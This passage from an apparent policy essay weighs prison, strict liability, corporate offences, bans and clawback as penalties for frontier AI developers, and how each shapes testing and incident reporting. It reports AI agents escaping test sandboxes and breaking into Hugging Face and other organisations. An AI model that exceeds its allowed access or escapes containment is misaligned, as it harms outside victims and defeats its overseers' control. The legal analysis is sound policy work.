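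Liability can even give developers worried about lawsuits a reason to release a model in the more dangerous way, by publishing its weights for anyone to download. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If attackers used a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the developer would have no such logs, and victims would find it harder to prove that the model was involved.

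Ramakrishnan is writing about damages, but an offence of recklessness would strengthen the incentive not to look for dangers, because awareness of the risk is part of the crime. Suppose an evaluation has a 30% chance of revealing a serious danger. If it does, the executive who ordered it will have to choose between an expensive delay and the risk of prison. An executive who suspects nothing and never orders the evaluation can keep to the release schedule and is at most negligent, not wilfully blind.

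Ramakrishnan accepts that a company can also use its tests to show that it took care. Developers also have to test their models to sell them. Nobody has measured which of these pressures is stronger inside AI companies. Staff would most likely keep testing but write less down. A researcher might give a warning by phone, or send it through the company's lawyers, hoping that legal privilege would keep it from prosecutors. Privilege would not cover the test results themselves, but an executive might never receive a written warning.

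### Incidents that nobody reports

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of its safety incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority extra information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

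Denmark changed its law on flight safety reporting in 2001. Reporting is mandatory, but nobody can be prosecuted on the basis of a report they file. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaking the confidentiality of a report is an offence. After two years, Denmark reported "a clear improvement in reporting" to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

This is fairly weak evidence about prison. Reports fell after publicity, not after a prosecution. The new law introduced confidentiality and protection from prosecution together, so their effects can't be separated, and there was no comparison group. Extra reports don't prove that flying became safer, either. AI companies couldn't copy the confidentiality in full, because an organisation whose computers a model has entered needs to know about it.

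Reporting can rise along with prosecutions. *Doctor as criminal*, a study of Japanese medicine from 1998 to 2008, found that doctors reported more deaths to the police while prosecutors charged more health workers. Japanese doctors must report unnatural deaths, and people often attribute the rise in reports to fear of prosecution for staying silent. The study could not confirm this, and some doctors may have wanted to obey a law they had just heard about. Still, it suggests that the threat of prosecution can encourage reporting when failing to report is a crime. The threat would work less well on AI companies, because a patient's death is much harder to hide than a model's unauthorized access to an outside server.

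Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, was also prosecuted for staying silent. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and did not tell the commission. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025.

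After Sullivan's conviction, many security officers said they feared taking the blame for breaches at their own companies. Surveys have found the same worry, but they mostly measure feelings, and some were run by firms that sell security products. They don't show that officers left the profession or reported breaches less often. The verdict may have made some officers quicker to report, since Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it.

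The closest thing to a test of AI companies came after the attack on Hugging Face, when Anthropic reread the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and announced that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Both announcements seem to have been voluntary. Slabe cites a legal analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who thought that the new state AI laws arguably did not require even the attack on Hugging Face to be reported.

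The threat of prison might have deterred Anthropic from searching its old transcripts, depending on the offence. The hacking law requires intent, so it posed little threat to staff who believed that the test environments were sealed. A recklessness offence would not have threatened them much either, if the misunderstanding was genuine. But under an offence based on negligence, like the one planned in Italy, announcing that staff had left a test environment open to the internet would have given prosecutors much of their case. A cautious lawyer might have advised against reading the transcripts, because the company could not know beforehand what it would find.

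Anthropic also had reasons to come forward. It presents itself as caring about safety, journalists were likely to ask every developer whether the same thing had happened there, and an employee might have leaked the story. The companies already faced some legal risk from President Trump's order on AI hacking cases, so a modest threat of prosecution does not always silence a developer. But nobody can know how many companies found an intrusion and said nothing, or decided not to look for one.

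The privilege against self-incrimination would make an investigation harder if individuals could be prosecuted. In the United States, a person can refuse to answer questions if the answers might help convict them. A company has no such right, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee. The law can therefore force a company to report an incident and produce its logs, but the engineer who knows why the test environment was open can refuse to explain.

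The government can compel that engineer to talk by promising not to use the testimony, or anything learned from it, against them. Investigators would then find out what went wrong. But to prosecute the engineer later, the government would have to prove that its evidence came from an independent source, which is often difficult.

### People and projects that move abroad

Critics of SB 1047 predicted that it would drive AI companies out of California, but the veto left that prediction untested. The pathogen study provides only weak evidence of how researchers respond across borders. After the American laws, international collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola.

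A frontier developer would find it hard to leave the country, because it needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and billions of dollars from investors. Leaving might not protect it from prosecution, since a country can apply its criminal law to a foreign company that sells a model there or whose model does damage there. A researcher can move much more easily, and one with job offers in two countries may prefer the country where a mistake cannot lead to prison.

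If the threat of prison drives researchers abroad, the harm depends on where they go. A researcher who moves from one careful company to another adds little risk. But if the new employer has weaker containment, the law has pushed a capable person into more dangerous work, and the country they left may still be harmed if a model escapes.

### Selective prosecution

A vague offence also gives prosecutors too much choice over whom to charge. If every frontier training run carries some small chance of catastrophe, a prosecutor could build a case against almost any developer, and might choose one that had annoyed the government. The president can fire the US attorney general, and voters elect the attorneys general of most states. OpenAI already complains that California's civil lawsuit singles it out. Defendants usually say this, and there may be nothing more to it, but being singled out would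 matter much more if the company's executives faced prison.

American courts offer little protection against selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants must show that prosecutors left similar people alone and did so for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a court could easily decide that no two of them were similar enough to compare.

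An official might be able to make a company drop a lawsuit, or change its chatbot's answers to voters, just by opening an investigation. The Ono case suggests that an acquittal years later would not repair the damage. Officials can abuse tax and fraud laws in the same way, so this risk is not a decisive objection to a new offence, but it is a good reason to keep the offence narrow. A legislature could also require a specialist regulator to find a breach before prosecutors could charge anyone, although that would help only if the regulator were independent.

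### Which safeguards would work

Requiring at least recklessness would protect people who make honest mistakes. Under that rule, prosecutors could not have charged the Ono obstetrician over the death itself unless they thought he had knowingly taken an unjustified risk. But the rule would also protect an executive who was unaware of a risk because they never ordered an evaluation. To remove that incentive to avoid evaluations, the law would also have to make skipping one a breach in itself.

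Protection for prompt reporting, on the Danish model, addresses silence more directly. Suppose the executive with the memo reports the model's escape within an hour. Full immunity would be far too generous, because anyone could risk other people's safety and then avoid prosecution by sending an email. A narrower rule would stop prosecutors from using the report but let them use the memo if they obtained it independently, perhaps from the researchers who wrote it. This is fairer but gives the executive less reason to report. One solution is to grant full immunity if nobody has been seriously hurt, and only the narrower protection after a disaster, which the company could seldom hide anyway.

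Exempting junior staff would weaken deterrence very little, since they rarely make the important decisions. It would also give investigators witnesses who have no reason to refuse to talk. The exemption should not cover an engineer who deliberately disables containment.

An exemption for safety research is harder to write. Testing for dangerous abilities is one of the main kinds of safety work, so a blanket exemption would have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A better rule would protect tests that a regulator had approved and that met its containment conditions, as Britain has proposed for companies checking whether their models can produce child abuse images. Small research groups would need a quick and cheap way to get approval, or they might give up the work, as some microbiologists did.

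The remaining safeguard is to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Suppose an executive who reports an incident has a 20% chance of a one-year sentence. An executive who hides it has a 10% chance of discovery, followed by a certain one-year sentence for the incident and an extra sentence for hiding it. Hiding carries the longer expected sentence only if the extra sentence is longer than a year. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the extra sentence has to be longer than nine years.

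Harsher penalties for concealment work much better alongside protection for people who report. If people who report an incident face no sentence, even a few months in prison for hiding it makes reporting the better choice. The penalty should apply only to people who knew about the incident and had a duty to report it, or it would create a new way to blame junior staff.

None of this affects a company that never looks for incidents, because it has nothing to conceal. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover the harm they cause. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might have to pay compensation personally if the company had not hired competent independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these measures would fully overcome the incentive not to look. But if inspectors could read a developer's test transcripts, an executive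 would gain much less by not reading them.

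## Alternatives: civil liability, corporate crime and bans from office

A legislature could avoid some of these drawbacks by making the company pay, or by taking away an executive's job and bonus instead of imprisoning them. A milder penalty is enough if it would still make the executive with the memo repair the test environment before approving the run.

### Making developers pay for harm and near misses

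Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that it failed to take a precaution a reasonable developer would have taken. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, thinks developers can meet this standard too easily. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make these models safe, the usual tests may not be enough.

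Weil would treat frontier development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, making the developer strictly liable for the foreseeable harm its models caused, however careful it had been. Customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices, and shareholders would bear the rest. The main attraction is that the government would not have to know which precautions work. The developer knows most about its own model, and it would have a financial reason to wait if it was not confident the model was safe.

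Strict liability alone does little about the worst disasters, because they would leave the developer unable to pay the damages. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, gives the example of a model that does modest harm but could have done much worse. Its developer had run a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million risk of wiping out humanity, which comes to 100 plus 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. Weil would recover that sum through punitive damages in the smaller cases that do reach court.

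This works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, each award has to cover a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. No award can usefully exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay, and Weil puts the largest current insurance policies at about $10 billion. With awards limited to that amount, those from 1,000 near misses would cover the cost of a disaster that killed a million people, but those from ten would cover only one that killed 10,000. At the same value per life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Even if developers could pay $1 trillion each time, it would take 80,000 near misses to cover that. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, the government may have to approve models in advance, as it does with drugs.

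Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits filed against five developers.

American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards above nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. A victim who lost $1 million could expect at most about $9 million in punitive damages, far less than $81 billion. A state could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

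Juries would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about. Weil is not too worried by this, because developers will take the right amount of care if juries overestimate the risk as often as they underestimate it. That is a reasonable defense of a system whose mistakes cost companies money, but it would be a poor defense of one that sends people to prison by mistake.

A more immediate problem is that somebody has to sue, and Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known near miss so far, chose not to.

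The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has written strict liability into a 2026 model bill for American states. Under Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a developer would be liable if its models killed 100 people, seriously injured 500 or did more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or if they significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could recover their full damages from any developer that had contributed to the model, and developers could not use the model's having acted on its own as a defence. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly fall below these thresholds, and the bill has no punitive damages for near misses.

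The bill may also make individuals liable. Its definition of a developer includes any "person" who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training, testing or release, but not passive investors or board members without that authority. On a literal reading, a chief executive who had taken every possible precaution could still personally owe whatever the victims could not collect from the company. A court might decide the clause was meant only for parent companies. If not, the bill would be harsher in one way than a criminal law based on recklessness, since it could bankrupt an executive who had done nothing wrong.

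Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes reducing liability instead. Developers could choose oversight by government-authorised private bodies, and in return victims could not sue them in tort over customers' misuse of their models. People harmed by that misuse would have to rely on those bodies having done their job. A developer whose model escaped without any customer's help would get no protection.

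### Making the company the criminal

Damages do not condemn anyone, so some lawyers want to convict the company. An American company can already be guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend this rule to AI, so that a court would treat a model's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the model and benefits from what it does.

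Slabe admires this idea but rejects it for three reasons. It ignores the company's precautions, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one. It requires a state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct that are expensive to investigate and hard to prove. Prosecutors would also have to fit a model's behaviour into crimes written for people. The break-in at Hugging Face also suggests that a rule that depends on control and benefit might not apply to the cases that worry people most, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents and gained nothing from the attack.

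Slabe's own proposal copies Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The company developed the system and deployed it, either publicly or internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove a state of mind for the model or any employee. Slabe puts the burden on the company because it has the evidence, and allows the due diligence defence because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries. The trial would in effect be a public examination of the company's safeguards.

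If the harm in July 2026 had been serious enough, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was not monitoring the tests as closely as it monitored many of its training runs. A jury might well have found that hard to excuse. But the offence would not cover a dangerous run that caused no harm. It might also not cover a model that escaped during training, unless the statute defined deployment very broadly.

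Besides fining a convicted company, courts could order it to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision, two options Slabe mentions. These orders could make another disaster less likely, regardless of who was to blame for the first.

One objection is that shareholders pay the fine while the people who made the decision keep their jobs. A $1 billion fine would cost an executive who owned 0.5% of the company about $5 million, a quarter of the $20 million that the executive in the earlier example stood to make by keeping to the release schedule. Slabe replies that a conviction also puts officers' careers and reputations at risk. That is true if people know who made the decision, but a prosecutor could convict the company without identifying anyone. Boeing settled over the 737 Max, and no employee was convicted. A legislature could add a clause punishing directors who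 consented to the company's offence, but that would be a form of individual criminal liability.

### Penalties in California and New York

Existing frontier AI laws are much milder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report certain incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company pays these penalties, and neither law fines its executives or removes them from their jobs.

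These sums would hardly affect a decision about a frontier model. A company that saves $30 million by skipping a precaution can afford a $1 million penalty. The laws are more useful for the information they produce, but that information has gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Under the statute, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

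Congress had not displaced either law by early December 2026. A House draft in June would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call (2026). Its sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which displaces less state law, according to a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, with a federal standard possible later.

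For now, states are relying on older laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's suit over the break-in seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the state's unfair competition law, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court treated the 80 or so alleged losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. The orders matter more, because anyone who knowingly defied one could be in contempt of court.

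The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names no executive as a defendant, but leaves room for up to 100 people or companies that the state may identify later. Florida's suit, which names Sam Altman, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

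### Bans, lost pay and personal fines

US bank regulators can fine executives and ban them from the industry without a prosecution. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, largely to meet sales targets. Prosecutors never charged the chief executive, John Stumpf, but he gave up about $69 million in pay. In 2020 he also agreed to pay the federal bank regulator $17.5 million and never to work in banking again.

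A similar ban could stop the executive with the memo from approving another training run, whatever their wealth or motives. British courts can disqualify an unfit company director for up to 15 years. But a ban has to cover any role with power over the company, not just a particular title. In 2018 Elon Musk settled a securities fraud case by paying $20 million and stepping down as Tesla's chairman for three years, but he remained chief executive. A banned AI executive could also move to a country that did not recognise the ban.

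Reclaiming pay, or clawback, reduces the reward for taking a risk. From 2015 British regulators required banks to be able to recover bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, which suits risks that take years to emerge. For an AI company, the rule would have to cover shares as well as bonuses. Clawback is still weak by itself. If an executive makes $20 million from an early release and has a 20% chance of losing it, they are still $16 million ahead on average. The total penalty would have to be $100 million to cancel the expected gain, so a legislature would need to add a large fine.

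The executive would also have to pay the fine personally. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, generally lets a company reimburse an officer's fines if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. Insurance may cover other costs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay an employee's regulatory fine or to insure against it. An AI law could do the same, although a company could still quietly raise the executive's salary in advance.

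Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law includes any of these sanctions. Such sanctions would fall on people with authority rather than junior staff, but they could still frighten a careful safety lead. A lifetime ban is a severe punishment for someone whose career is in AI, and a regulator could usually impose it on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need.

### How they compare with prison

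| Measure | Pressure on the person deciding | Condemnation | What has to be proved | Likely effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with punitive damages | Indirect, through the company's value | Mild | The model caused the harm; for punitive damages, how much worse it could have been | Mixed, because test records help victims |
| Slabe's corporate offence | Indirect | Strong, but of the company | Serious harm and deployment; the company must prove its precautions | Encourages record-keeping, some of it for show |
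| SB 53 and RAISE Act penalties | Slight | Mild | A breach of a published framework or a reporting duty, or a misleading statement | Forces some disclosure |
| Bans, clawback and personal fines | Direct | Moderate | Personal misconduct, usually to a civil standard | Executives have a reason to hide mistakes |
| Prison for recklessness | Direct and severe | Strong, of the person | Awareness of an unjustified risk, beyond reasonable doubt | Witnesses may refuse to talk |

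Bans and personal fines are the closest rivals to prison as deterrents, because they fall on the person who decides and are easier to impose. If the lower burden of proof meant a 15% chance of a ban, against a 2% chance of prison, a ten-year ban would mean an expected year and a half out of the industry, while a five-year sentence would mean an expected 36.5 days in prison. A founder who wants to build powerful AI might fear the ban more, but it would hardly deter an executive about to retire.

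A ban condemns less strongly than a criminal conviction, though. If an executive read a warning that people could die, went ahead anyway to beat a rival, and a hospital patient died as a result, losing their job would seem a very small penalty compared with the sentences courts give reckless drivers.

The alternatives differ most in how they affect a company's record-keeping. A recklessness offence gives executives a reason to avoid written warnings. Slabe's offence gives the company a reason to keep records, because without evidence of its precautions it would lose its case. It might lead to defensive paperwork like that which South Korean companies wrote for their chief executives, but a prosecutor could compare the paperwork with the test logs. Strict liability falls in between. The developer pays damages whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has less to gain from ignorance, but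 its tests can still help a victim prove what caused the harm.

Civil cases can also make companies guarded. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state also complains that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI calls its response to the break-in "extensive and transparent", according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the state is right, a company can withhold a lot even when none of its staff face prison.

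Choosing a civil remedy would not necessarily persuade engineers to talk either. As long as a prosecutor could charge them with manslaughter or another existing crime, they could refuse to answer questions in a civil case too. To get their evidence, the legislature would still have to protect them from prosecution. Some of the milder measures also rely on the threat of prison. A British director who ignores a disqualification can be jailed for up to two years, because a fine alone would not keep a rich executive out of the job.
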